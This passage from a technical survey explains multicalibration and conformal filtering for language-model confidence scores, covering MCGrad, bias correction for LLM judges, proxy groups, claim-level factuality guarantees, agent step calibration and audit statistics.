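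Fitting the correction on the model's own training data rarely helped, and on credit defaults it often raised the worst-group error by 0.05 to 0.1. This is easy to do by accident with a language model, because its training text may contain the benchmark questions later used for calibration.

### Letting decision trees find the groups

All of these tests used groups that somebody had listed. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs only a list of features. Meta uses it on hundreds of prediction models, which together make over a million predictions per second.

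MCGrad uses gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts examples with yes-or-no questions, such as whether a user is under 30, and each leaf at the end of a branch adjusts the scores of the examples that reach it. Boosting adds many small trees one at a time, each fitted to the errors that remain. Each leaf is a group selected because its scores were wrong. MCGrad also includes the current score among the features, so a leaf can be a group within a range of scores, such as users under 30 who score above 0.70, which is what multicalibration has to check.

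One round of fitting gives

new log-odds = θ · (old log-odds + sum of the trees' adjustments),

where θ is a single number close to 1. Once the trees have reduced the log loss as far as they can, the average error is close to zero in every leaf they could have formed. However, those leaves depend on the old scores, which the trees have just changed. MCGrad therefore runs another round with the new scores as a feature, and continues until the log loss on held-back examples stops falling. If the first round doesn't help, it leaves the original scores alone.

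A leaf must contain at least 160 examples, and the sum of f(1 − f) over them must reach 20, where f is an example's score. Leaves with scores close to 0 or 1 therefore need more examples, about 2,000 at a score of 0.99. Without these requirements, the scores in a leaf that happened to contain only failures could drop to nearly zero.

Tax and colleagues tested MCGrad on 11 tables, starting from a logistic regression. Over a large collection of groups formed by combining features, MCGrad lowered the multicalibration error by 56% on average, compared with 10% for isotonic regression and 1% for patching. On the short list of groups that patching had been given, patching reduced the error by 36%, while MCGrad reduced it by 54% without having the list.

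At Meta, 24 of 27 models did significantly better in live tests with MCGrad than with Platt scaling. In a separate comparison of 120 models, MCGrad improved the log loss of 89% and the expected calibration error of 86%. But in a later batch of 65 models, calibration error rose by at least 26% for about one model in ten. Tax and colleagues examined some of the failures in the first batch, and most came from mistakes in setting up the data, such as training and testing on different populations. A service that fits its correction on benchmark questions and applies it to its users' questions creates the same mismatch.

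Tax and colleagues conclude that their results contradict those of Hansen and colleagues, who found that isotonic regression is often competitive and that multicalibration can reduce predictive performance. The studies are not directly comparable. On the 11 tables, MCGrad could use every feature to improve a simple logistic regression, so some of its gain came from being a better predictor. That explanation is weaker for the 27 models at Meta, which were already boosted trees.

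### Judges that prefer long answers

Tax and colleagues suggest applying MCGrad to text through embeddings but did not try it. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* did, for language models that judge which of two answers a person would prefer. Such judges have known biases. They may favour the answer shown first, the longer answer, or an answer from their own family of models. The paper treats each bias as miscalibration within groups of comparisons:

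- Length: the first answer is shorter than the second, longer, or equally long.
- Family: neither answer, one of them, or both come from the judge's own family.
- Position: every comparison has an answer in first place, so position alone can't separate one comparison from another. The researchers therefore sorted each pair alphabetically by the name of the model that wrote it, and grouped the comparisons by whether the judge saw the pair in that order.

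The judge, Muse-Glimmer-30B, reported its confidence that people would prefer the first answer, and people supplied the labels. The researchers embedded both answers, subtracted one embedding from the other, and compressed the difference to between 4 and 32 numbers. MCGrad received these numbers and the judge's confidence, but not the groups.

A correction that works on embeddings can miss a bias that the embeddings don't reflect. The paper proves a limit on what can remain. For a group g and a band B of scores,

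remaining bias ≤ [ ατ + P(B) · (λφ + χψ) ] / P(g and B).

The first term, ατ, is calibration slack, the error that the fitting procedure tolerates. The other terms depend on the embedding:

- λ is the typical size of the judge's errors that the embedding does not reflect.
- φ is the uncertainty about group membership that remains once the embedding is known.
- χ is the systematic error that the embedding does reflect but the correction has not removed.
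- ψ measures how poorly the correction's own functions approximate the group, as far as the embedding reveals it.

Because these are multiplied together, a bias can disappear even if the embedding contains no information about the group, as long as it reflects the judge's errors.

A simple case shows that the term λφ is sometimes unavoidable. Suppose a judge always answers 0.50, and people prefer the first answer 70% of the time in one half of the comparisons and 30% in the other. If the embedding is the same for every comparison, any correction must be the same for both halves. λ is 0.20 and φ is 0.50. Dividing their product, 0.10, by each half's share of the comparisons, ½, gives 0.20, which is exactly the judge's error in each half.

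The software can solve this by adding a column that marks the group, with a 1 for members and a 0 for everyone else. Membership is then certain, so φ is zero, and the correction can use the column directly, so ψ is also zero. Both products are therefore zero, leaving only the calibration slack.

The table gives the multicalibration error, in per cent, for the raw judge, the corrected judge, and the judge corrected with the groups named. A later section explains this statistic.

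| Benchmark | Comparisons | Position | Length | Family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU (safety) | 73,900 | 12.3 → 2.8 → 2.6 | 22.5 → 5.6 → 2.8 | – |
| ArenaExpl (chat) | 53,800 | 16.1 → 3.7 → 2.5 | 16.2 → 4.5 → 2.6 | 16.1 → 2.6 → 2.5 |
| PPE (multilingual chat) | 10,200 | 15.0 → 5.4 → 3.7 | 16.1 → 7.5 → 4.0 | 15.0 → 4.8 → 4.6 |
| RewardBench | 3,000 | 7.4 → 6.9 → 4.7 | 13.1 → 5.2 → 4.7 | 6.8 → 5.2 → 4.6 |
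| MTBench | 709 | 15.9 → 13.4 → 12.5 | 16.2 → 13.5 → 12.3 | 12.0 → 11.9 → 11.6 |

Most of the improvement came without naming any contexts, and it was largest on the datasets with the most labels. Little changed on MTBench, but each test fold had only about 140 comparisons, so much of the remaining error there is probably noise.

Naming the group helped most with length, although a classifier could already tell from the embedding which answer was longer about 92% of the time. On PKU, a classifier could only guess the position group from the embedding, yet the correction removed most of the position bias even without naming the group, and naming it added little. The embedding presumably reflected the judge's errors there, which is consistent with the bound. With a smaller judge or a separate embedding model, naming the group still helped in most cases, but a few errors rose slightly.

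Methods aimed at a single bias left the others in place. Running the judge on both orders of the answers and averaging the results gave the lowest position error on RewardBench (6.1). But over all three biases and their combinations, this method's error was 11.7, compared with 7.3 for the correction without named groups.

The correction also made the judge more accurate.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, raw | Accuracy, corrected | Log loss, raw | Log loss, Platt | Log loss, corrected |
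|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| ArenaExpl | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| PPE | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| RewardBench | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| MTBench | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.41 |

Accuracy changes only when a score crosses ½ and reverses the judge's choice. If the reversed choices are calibrated and have an average confidence of 0.60, 60% of them are right, up from 40% before the reversal. The paper proves that such reversals raise accuracy whenever their average confidence exceeds ½ by more than the calibration slack.

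Some of this gain may not come from calibration, because the trees take the embeddings of both answers as input and can learn what people prefer regardless of the judge's output. Comparing the results with those of a classifier trained on the embeddings alone would show how much the judge still contributes.

### When software assigns the wrong group

Adding a membership column is easy for length, which software can count. For "about a medicine or dose", the column contains an annotating model's guess. Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, work out what such guesses can do to calibration on the real group. They assume that someone has measured how often the guessed group, or proxy, is wrong. Then

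error on the true group ≤ error on the proxy + min( e, √(e · Brier) ),

where e is the share of all pairs that the proxy misassigns, and both errors are multiplied by the group's share of all pairs.

For average errors, the two sides differ only on misassigned pairs, and no score can be off by more than 1, so the difference is at most e. The square-root version of the bound follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and is smaller only when the Brier score is below e. Brier scores reported for question answering are usually between 0.1 and 0.25, so this would require a very poor annotator.

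Of the medical service's 1,000 graded answers scoring 0.80, 240 are about a medicine or dose, and 70% of those are correct. Suppose the annotating model misses 30 of the 240 and wrongly includes 30 other answers, so e is 60/1,000, or 0.06. Even if the score is perfectly calibrated on the annotated group, the bound allows an average error of up to 0.06/0.24, or 0.25, on the true group.

The actual error would probably be much smaller. If the mistakes have nothing to do with whether an answer is correct, the annotated group is 72% correct and the remaining answers are 83% correct. The average score on real medicine questions is then 0.73 instead of 0.70. But the 30 missed questions get 0.83, so the people who asked them see a score 13 points too high.

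Bharti and colleagues tested the bound on census tables and chest X-rays, with race, sex or both hidden from the model. On 127,118 X-rays, correcting a decision tree on the proxy groups lowered the bound from 0.42 to 0.13. Two better models started with bounds of 0.11 and 0.12, although their error on the proxy groups was only 0.03. Most of the remaining bound came from the proxies' mistakes, which further calibration cannot remove.

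A low error rate can be misleading for small groups. On the income data, the proxy for Black women was wrong for 2.7% of people. Black women make up 2.2% of Hansen and colleagues' version of that table, so a proxy that assigned nobody to the group would have been wrong less often. A developer who checks an annotating model should therefore look beyond overall accuracy and also count how many of a group's actual members the model finds, and how many of the examples it assigns to the group belong there.

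### When a model supplies the labels

The CaLLM experiments corrected their judges towards human preferences. Many services instead use a model's verdicts as the labels. Calibration error measured on those labels can't reveal that model's bias, because the score and the labels share it.

Adding groups can even make the confidence scores worse. Suppose 75% of short answers and 75% of long answers are correct, but the grader marks a larger share of the long ones as correct.

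| Invented figures | Share correct | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Long answers | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.885 |

If half the answers are long, a correction without groups gives every answer a score of about 0.84, which is 9 points too high. Grouping by length gives short answers a score of 0.80 and long ones 0.885. These scores match the grader's verdicts better, but they are still about 9 points too high on average. The score for long answers is now 13.5 points too high, and the Brier score measured against the truth is slightly worse than without groups.

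Staff can correct for this by grading some answers of each length themselves, to estimate the share of correct answers the grader accepts (a) and the share of wrong answers it accepts (b). If the grader accepts a share r of all answers, the share that is correct is (r − b)/(a − b). For long answers, this gives (0.885 − 0.60)/(0.98 − 0.60) = 0.75. Dividing by 0.38 magnifies sampling error 2.6 times, so reaching the same precision takes about seven times as many model-graded answers, in addition to the human-graded ones. Staff have to make the correction separately for every group in which the grader might behave differently.

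### Several completions for one prompt

As with the coding problems, answers to the same question are correlated, because a hard question tends to produce many wrong answers. If the correlation in correctness is 0.5, 1,000 graded answers to 100 questions, ten per question, provide about as much information as 182 independent answers (1,000/(1 + 9 × 0.5)). Answers to the same prompt must also all go in either the fitting set or the test set, as they did in the CaLLM experiments.

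Scores can also become miscalibrated when a service generates several answers and shows only the one with the highest score. Suppose the answers scoring 0.80 come equally from easy questions, where 90% of them are right, and hard ones, where 70% are. If higher-scoring answers replace two-thirds of the 0.80 answers on easy questions but none on hard ones, only a quarter of the 0.80 answers that users see come from easy questions, and 75% of those shown are correct instead of 80%. The service should therefore fit its correction on the answers it shows.

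### What remains of the guarantee

The core of the theory applies to text unchanged, because its proofs use only the score, the label and a 0 or 1 for each group, whether these describe a loan or a paragraph. If a group consists of the examples for which the annotating model outputs "yes", and the label records whether the grader accepts the answer, then a score can be multicalibrated on text in exactly the same sense as on a table, given enough fresh and independent examples.

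When "medicine" and "correct" have their ordinary meanings, the guarantee depends on how often the annotator and the grader make mistakes, which staff can estimate from a sample checked by hand. Protection for groups that nobody named depends on what the embedding reflects, which is harder to check. The CaLLM bound shows when a correction should work but cannot be used to confirm that it has, because λ involves the true probability for each comparison, which nobody can observe.

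Moving from tables to text loses the broad guarantee that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues gave, which covers every subgroup that a simple computation can pick out. An auditor can tell which subgroups those are when a table has named columns, but in an embedding they are unnamed regions that change whenever the service replaces its embedding model. Rare groups have the least protection. If the embedding carries no information about a group that makes up one pair in a hundred, an unseen error of only 0.05 allows a bias of 0.50 within that group. The medical service therefore can't rely on MCGrad to find questions about children's doses. It has to name that group, check by hand which questions belong to it, and have people grade the answers.

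## Long answers: scoring claims and whole texts

Suppose a biography of 24 claims has a confidence score of 0.80. This could mean that 80% of the claims are correct, or that the whole text has an 80% chance of containing no errors. These two quantities can differ widely. Suppose 95% of the claims in a large set of such biographies are correct. If errors occur independently, only about 29% of the biographies are free of errors (0.95²⁴). If the model confused people who share a name and got every claim wrong in 5% of the biographies, the other 95% are free of errors. If the errors are spread so that every biography contains at least one, no biography is free of errors.

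A system can avoid the ambiguity by splitting the text into claims and scoring each one, which helps readers who want to know which facts to check. If people will use the text as a whole, the system can instead remove doubtful claims until everything left is correct with a stated probability.

### Splitting a text

A language model usually splits the answer, following an instruction to produce small, independent claims and add nothing. In an example from *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024), a sentence about Abraham Lincoln yields separate claims that he was born in Idaho (false) and that he was the 16th president (true).

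Nobody has settled how small a claim should be. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) leaves the question open and assumes that some splitter is available. The choice affects the results, because a wrong date and place of birth count as one error or two depending on how the splitter divides the text. Splitters also produce near-duplicates. In an example from Liu and Wu, five of the eight claims in a filtered biography of H. G. Wells say in slightly different words that he was a pioneer of science fiction or famous for it. Easy repeats like these raise the share of correct claims without adding information.

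### What a claim's score means

For claim scores, the earlier definitions apply with a claim in place of a whole completion. The averages are then over claims, so texts with more claims have more influence. If one biography has 20 correct claims out of 40 and another has 9 out of 10, then 58% of all the claims are correct, but the biographies are on average 70% correct. Weighting each claim by one over the number of claims in its text gives every text the same influence.

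Claims in the same text also tend to fail together. If two claims have chances p₁ and p₂ of being correct, and ρ is the correlation between them, the chance that both are correct is

p₁p₂ + ρ · √( p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂) ).

If two claims each have a 0.80 probability of being correct, the probability that both are correct is 0.64 if they are independent and 0.72 if their correlation ρ is 0.5. So when errors cluster, multiplying the claim scores underestimates the probability that the whole text is correct, even if the scores are perfectly calibrated. Clustering also means that each label adds less information, as happens with several answers to one question. With a correlation of 0.2, 200,000 claims from texts of 24 claims each provide about as much information as 36,000 independent claims.

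A group can be defined by a property of the claim ("states a date"), the text ("is longer than a page") or the prompt ("asks about an obscure person"). Only properties of the claim can distinguish between claims in the same text. A correction for obscure people, for example, lowers the scores of two claims in a biography by the same amount if they start at the same score, even if one gives a birth date and the other an occupation. A guarantee about whole texts requires groups of texts, but these can still be defined by the claims they contain, as in "contains a dose".

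### Biographies of 8,541 people

Liu and Wu were the first to apply multicalibration to claims from long texts. They had Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct each write biographies of 8,541 people who appear in a collection of real Google queries and answers. Llama's biographies contained 206,620 claims, about 24 per biography, and Mistral's contained 297,714, about 35 per biography.

Liu and Wu formed the groups using Wikidata, a public database of facts. They used each person's region of nationality, sex or gender, and number of properties recorded in Wikidata, along with whether the person plays professional sport and whether they have an entry in the film database IMDb. The number of properties is a proxy for how much information about the person is available online. Liu and Wu defined groups by single attributes and pairs of attributes, then dropped any group with less than 5% of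 the test set, which left 77 overlapping groups.

They tried three initial scores: agreement with four other biographies of the same person, the probability of "True", and a stated rating from 1 to 5. They fitted the corrections on 80% of the people, tested them on the rest, and averaged the results over ten random splits. The table gives the squared calibration error over all claims and in the worst group.

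| Model and initial score | Platt, all claims | Platt, worst group | IGHB, worst group | Regression on groups, all claims | Regression on groups, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, agreement | 0.00022 | 0.05791 | 0.01481 | 0.00015 | 0.00628 |
| Llama, "True" | 0.00036 | 0.06025 | 0.01798 | 0.00022 | 0.00697 |
| Llama, stated | 0.00013 | 0.06709 | 0.01315 | 0.00023 | 0.00730 |
| Mistral, agreement | 0.00029 | 0.05729 | 0.01660 | 0.00013 | 0.00487 |
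| Mistral, "True" | 0.00047 | 0.07054 | 0.01417 | 0.00015 | 0.00587 |
| Mistral, stated | 0.00034 | 0.07080 | 0.01453 | 0.00015 | 0.00653 |

In the first row, the worst group's error after Platt scaling is about 263 times the overall error. These errors are squared, so the typical miss is only 16 times as large in the worst group, at 24 percentage points compared with about 1.5 overall. Regression with group indicators reduces the worst group's miss to about 8 points, and lowers the overall error in five of the six rows.

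With agreement as the initial score, the worst group for both models was people from Europe or the Middle East with fewer than 25 Wikidata properties. The five groups that gained most from regression all contained people with few properties, so calibrating only on whether little is recorded about a person might have achieved much of the improvement.

Groups helped more here than in question answering. Regression lowered the Brier score by 0.007 to 0.014 compared with Platt scaling, while the largest gain Detommaso and colleagues found from using groups was 0.0042. How much is known about a person probably predicts a model's errors better than which cluster an exam question belongs to.

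Liu and Wu call their regression method multicalibration, although it guarantees only multiaccuracy. Their error measure is stricter than that guarantee because it compares scores with accuracy at five levels within each group. By that measure, the scores came close to multicalibration on these biographies, but the method does not guarantee the same result on other data.

The labels are a weaker part of the study. Llama 2 7B Chat split the biographies into claims and, with help from a smaller model, judged whether Wikipedia supported them. People with few Wikidata properties probably have short Wikipedia articles, so true claims about them are more likely to lack support. Part of the gap in the worst group may therefore come from short articles rather than invented facts, in which case the corrected scores are too low for claims about those people.

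### Removing claims until the rest are correct

Conformal prediction provides a guarantee for a new case by ranking it among past cases with known outcomes. It usually produces a set of possible answers that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − α. Mohri and Hashimoto apply it to text by treating an output as the set of all statements that imply it. For example, the set for "Born in Kentucky" includes every more exact birthplace in Kentucky. Removing claims makes a text less specific and its set larger, and a text with no claims left is trivially correct.

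In practice the method needs n texts whose claims someone has checked, and it works as follows:

1. Score every claim in these texts.
2. For each text, find r, the highest score of any false claim, or 0 if there is none. Removing every claim that scores r or less leaves only correct claims.
3. Sort the n values of r and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
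4. In a new text, remove every claim that scores at or below the threshold.

Suppose nine checked biographies have these values of r:

0, 0.15, 0.30, 0.35, 0.42, 0.50, 0.58, 0.66, 0.91.

For a guarantee of 80%, k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is 0.66. If the claims in a new biography score 0.95, 0.88, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.40, the method keeps the first three. The guarantee holds because the new biography's r is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, and in eight of them it is no higher than the threshold.

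For 90%, k is 9, the threshold rises to 0.91, and only one claim remains. For 95%, k would be 10, but there are only nine values, so the system has to remove every claim. A 95% guarantee requires at least 19 checked texts.

Clustered errors are not a problem here, because each text contributes a single number however its errors are arranged. The claim scores needn't be calibrated either, though poor scores lead to more deletions. The main assumption is that the new text comes from the same source as the checked texts.

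Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 outputs from each of three datasets. They labelled the outputs themselves because they had found extensive errors in crowd workers' labels. Scoring claims by their agreement with five further samples, they raised the share of error-free biographies from under a third to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. Removing a quarter of the claims in answers to search questions raised the share of error-free answers by about 15 percentage points, as did removing a tenth of the steps in answers to mathematics problems.

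The guarantee holds on average over both the possible sets of checked texts and new texts. With 25 texts to set the threshold and 25 to test it, the share of error-free outputs had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points.

The number of claims that survive filtering is a poor measure of whether the useful ones were kept. In one of Liu and Wu's examples, the ordinary method kept the claim that Amy Winehouse left a lasting impact on the music industry and removed the claim that she was a British singer and songwriter. In a medical answer, the filter could remove a true warning about a drug interaction, which would make the answer more dangerous even though every remaining sentence was correct.

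### Guarantees within groups

With a single threshold, 90% of texts can be error-free overall but far fewer on obscure subjects. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, let the threshold depend on features of the prompt and response. They fit the threshold by quantile regression, which estimates the value that a chosen share of the r's stay below. If the features are group indicators, the guarantee holds in every listed group, even if the groups overlap.

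They tested this on 8,516 biographies by GPT-3.5-Turbo, allowing up to three false claims in each because the claim scores were poor predictors of correctness. With a single threshold for all biographies, the share that met this standard varied with how often people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. With the flexible threshold, the share stayed close to the target at every level of popularity. The system kept more claims about popular people and fewer about obscure ones.

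Liu and Wu made the same kind of comparison with their 77 groups. One of their methods starts with a common threshold. It then repeatedly finds the group furthest from the target, after weighting by size, and gives its members a threshold computed from that group alone. The other method is a quantile regression with group indicators. The ordinary versions of both methods met the target almost exactly overall, but their average error across groups reached 0.1 in some settings, so with a target of 80%, a group's actual rate could be 70% or 90%.

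Using the groups reduced the average error in every setting, with little change in the number of claims kept. The error for individual groups could still increase. In Llama's biographies, at a target of 90%, the iterative method increased the error for Asian and Pacific people without an IMDb entry from 2.7 to 4.0 points.

The improvement was smaller than for claim scores, perhaps because each biography gives only one value of r. There were about 6,800 biographies for setting thresholds, compared with 165,000 of Llama's claims for fitting scores. When Liu and Wu repeated the study with 683 people, the groups still helped calibrate claim scores but no longer improved the guarantees for whole biographies.

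### Keeping more of the text

A high guarantee can remove most of an answer. Cherian and colleagues give the example of a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, where a 90% guarantee removes nearly the whole answer and a 63% guarantee keeps almost all of it. They therefore choose the guaranteed probability for each prompt so that at least 70% of the claims should remain. On a set of medical questions, the resulting probabilities ranged from about 50% to 85%.

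The 63% is then a confidence score for the shortened text and has to be calibrated like any other. Cherian and colleagues guarantee that, within each listed group, texts with a stated probability between 70% and 80% are free of false claims 70% to 80% of the time. This is almost the definition of multicalibration, except that their guarantee averages over possible calibration sets, whereas multicalibration concerns the score fitted on the set at hand. A patient can at least see the 63%, and may reasonably find it too low to act on.

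They also learned a better claim score by combining four existing scores to keep as many claims as possible. At a fixed 90%, this raised the share of claims kept on the medical questions from 24% to 39%.

*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies the threshold to a running product of claim scores instead of to each score separately. The system sorts the claims from highest to lowest score and keeps adding them while the product stays above the threshold. With scores of 0.99, 0.97, 0.90 and 0.70, the products are 0.99, 0.96, 0.86 and 0.60, so a threshold of 0.80 keeps three claims. The product would be the true chance that all the kept claims are correct only if the scores were exact and the claims independent. The guarantee doesn't depend on either condition, because the system sets the threshold from checked texts, separately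 for each group.

At a 90% target on medical questions, this method kept 50% of the claims, compared with 31% for Cherian and colleagues' method and 2% for a single threshold. On biographies, the figures were 25%, 11% and 1%. Some of the gain may come from the claim scores, which combined the verdicts of three large models, while Cherian and colleagues' method relied on repeated sampling. The groups did not overlap within any one test. When Noh and colleagues set the thresholds on easy questions for an 80% target and tested them on hard ones, 65% to 77% of answers were error-free, depending on the group.

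Most of these results concern biographies and medical questions, with answers from models released in 2022 or 2023. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) covers eight subjects, including cities, films and inventions, but has only 300 texts per subject for training, calibration and testing combined. None of these studies calibrates on groups of claims, such as dates or doses, where errors may matter most.

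Arguments are harder to filter than lists of facts, because deleting one step can leave the next without support. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* therefore requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as correct. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) takes a simpler approach to long scientific answers and grades only the final conclusion, so its scores don't measure whether the reasoning behind it is sound.

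### Agents that work in many steps

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in a series of steps, such as searching the web or running code. These steps resemble the claims in a text, except that each step builds on the results of earlier ones.

Multiplying calibrated scores for an agent's steps does not guarantee a calibrated score for the whole run. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) show this with a coin flip in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. If two steps both succeed only on heads, the calibrated score for each is 0.5 and the product is 0.25, but the run succeeds half the time. If the second step instead succeeds only on tails, the product is still 0.25, but the run always fails. They also found that in ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents carry out chores, success at one step was associated with success at earlier steps, so multiplying the steps' success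 rates underestimated how reliable the runs were. The product is even less appropriate for an agent that can notice a failed step and try again.

*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) considers three other ways to combine step scores: taking the last, the average or the lowest. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) instead predicts the outcome of the run directly, from features of the whole process, and *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) predicts it from the internal states of coding agents. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) trains an agent to state a confidence at each step that matches the final outcome. In ALFWorld, this reduced the expected calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without making the agent less successful.

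Step number is a natural context for calibrating an agent's confidence. Lin and colleagues had an agent answer 300 questions that required combining facts from several articles, and at each step it stated the probability that its final answer would be right. Fitting one curve to all 954 steps lowered the calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028. But the error at the worst step number was still 0.260, and a simulation of a perfectly calibrated score showed that chance was unlikely to explain such a large difference.

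They note that calibrating on score and position together would be a stronger requirement, but their sample was too small to divide by both. They also list a multicalibration-style guarantee for products of step scores as an open problem. Calibration by kind of task, tool or user remains largely untested for agents. It would also need many labels, since a run of 50 steps has only one final outcome.

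## Checking the score and keeping it valid

A correction always looks good on the answers used to fit it, so someone has to grade new answers to check whether the score is right.

### An audit, step by step

The staff of the medical service could audit their corrected score like this:

1. Draw a random sample of scored answers that the service actually showed to users.
2. Keep different wordings of one question together, either all in the fitting set or all in the audit. If "ibuprofen dose, child 20 kg" was in the fitting set and "how much ibuprofen for a 20-kilo child?" is in the audit, the audit partly measures memory.
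3. Grade the answers without seeing their scores.
4. For every context promised to users, compare the average score with the share correct. Repeat this for low, middle and high scores where there are enough labels.
5. Do the same for a few groups that played no part in the fitting.
6. Compute the Brier score and a measure of how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones.

The audit labels must also not have influenced the choice of groups, levels or stopping point. If the staff change the correction because of an audit, that audit's labels become fitting labels, and the next audit needs new labels.

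| Context (invented figures) | Answers | Average score | Share correct | 95% interval for share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 3,000 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.77–0.79 |
| About a medicine or dose | 720 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.66–0.72 |
| About a child | 450 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.66–0.74 |
| About a medicine or dose for a child | 135 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.46–0.63 |
| In Spanish | 600 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.70–0.78 |
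| From a clinician's account | 900 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.78–0.84 |
| None of these contexts | 1,100 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.83–0.87 |
| Over 100 words (not used in fitting) | 380 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.65–0.75 |

The average gap over the five promised contexts is about two percentage points, but the largest, for children's doses, is seven. Children's doses pass only because the interval is so wide that the score could be right or 16 points too high. The clearest failure is in long questions, which nobody had thought to include when fitting.

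The confidence score has a Brier score of 0.147, compared with 0.172 for a constant score of 0.78. A randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one 75% of the time. Readers need these two figures to tell whether the score separates correct answers from wrong ones within a context.

### Why a perfect score does not measure zero

Squared gaps cannot cancel, so chance always adds to them. Suppose a score of 0.80 is perfectly calibrated and a bin holds 20 answers. The expected squared gap between score and share correct is

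0.8 × 0.2 / 20 = 0.008.

The absolute gap, which the ECE uses, averages about 0.07. For a whole group of n answers, the noise in the group calibration error is the sum of p(1 − p) over the score levels p that contain answers, divided by n. Using more levels therefore raises the measured error of a perfectly calibrated score.

Some published differences are no larger than this. In the audit by Detommaso and colleagues, IGLB and logistic scaling differ by less than 0.008 in 14 of the 16 MMLU subjects. The audit tested both methods on the same answers, so they share some of the noise. A small difference may therefore be real, but the table alone is not enough to establish that.

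The topic errors that Fedorova and colleagues report for MMLU are harder to interpret. Their 4,126 test answers fall into 39 overlapping topics, with about 160 answers per topic, and they used ten score bins. Even a perfectly calibrated score would show an error of about 0.010 in a topic of that size if its answers occupied all ten bins, and about 0.005 if they occupied five. The measured averages were 0.008 with topic groups, 0.010 with reasoning groups and 0.011 without any groups, so all three methods could be close to perfect by this measure. On PopQA, the drop from 0.041 to 0.009 is much too large to dismiss in this way.

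Sampling noise biases estimates of calibration error upward, and *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that this bias grows as the true error shrinks. It can make a miscalibrated score rank above a calibrated one. In bins of 20 answers, a perfectly calibrated score of 0.50 has an average estimated squared error of 0.0125, while a score of 0.90 on answers that are 95% correct has an average of only 0.0049. *T-Cal* (2022) constructs a similar case, in which the usual estimate is lower on average for the miscalibrated score.

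Subtracting the expected noise from each bin's squared gap partly corrects the problem. If 17 of 20 answers scoring 0.80 are correct, the squared gap is 0.0025 and the estimated noise is 0.85 × 0.15 / 19 = 0.0067, which leaves −0.0042. Keeping negative values allows chance errors to cancel when averaged over many bins. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) also proposes a correction for absolute gaps, though only as a heuristic. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), tests based on the uncorrected estimate reject well-calibrated models too often.

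### Measuring error in units of noise

Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, avoid bins altogether and divide each group's error by the error that chance would cause. For a group of n answers:

1. Sort the answers from the lowest score to the highest.
2. Keep a running total that starts at 0. For a correct answer, add 1 minus its score. For a wrong one, subtract its score.
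3. Let D be the highest value of the total minus the lowest, divided by n.
4. Divide D by σ = √( Σ f(1 − f) ) / n, where f is each answer's score.

If the score is calibrated, the total fluctuates without a trend, and D/σ averages at most about 1.6. If the score is too high over some range, the total falls steadily there. D is the largest total error over any stretch of scores, so an error at low scores cannot cancel an opposite one at high scores.

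In the earlier medical example, 50% of the answers scoring 0.60 and 90% of those scoring 0.80 were correct. With a thousand answers at each score, the running total falls to −100 and then climbs back to 0, so D is 0.05. The noise scale σ is 0.01, so D/σ is 5, which is strong evidence of miscalibration. With only 200 answers in total, the same D would be 1.6 times σ, about what a perfectly calibrated score produces.

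D measures the size of the error, and D/σ measures it in units of noise. As Tax and colleagues explain, an error of 0.05 could be 20 noise units in one dataset and 2 in another. In the second dataset, the error may be due to chance.

The statistic for a collection of groups is the largest D/σ among them. Guy and colleagues multiply it by σ for the full sample to convert it back to a size between 0 and 1. The percentages given earlier for model judges come from a similar conversion. For a single group, *Calibration of P-values for calibration and for deviation of a subpopulation* (2022) gives the distribution for computing a p-value from D/σ. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* treats values above 4.71, which corresponds to a p-value of 1 in 100,000, as strong evidence of miscalibration.

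When there are many groups, the worst one will look bad even if the score is perfectly calibrated. To find out how bad, auditors can replace each real outcome with a random one that is "correct" with probability equal to the score, recompute the largest ratio, and repeat this a thousand times. If the real ratio is larger than nearly all the simulated ones, it is unlikely to be due to chance, as long as the answers are to separate questions.

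Guy and colleagues tested their statistic on census data from 134,094 Californian households, predicting which had a tablet computer. They created up to 1,000 groups by picking a feature at random, keeping the households above or below its median, and repeating until about ten households remained. After isotonic regression, D for the full test set was 0.0037, slightly less than chance would produce, but D for the worst group was still about six noise units. Without the noise adjustment, the largest D in any group rose from 0.41 to 0.53 after isotonic regression, because it came from tiny groups in which chance alone would give about 0.2.

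Auditors of text can create groups in the same way from features such as question length or the number of digits in the answer. In the medical audit, the ratio for long questions is at least 3.2.

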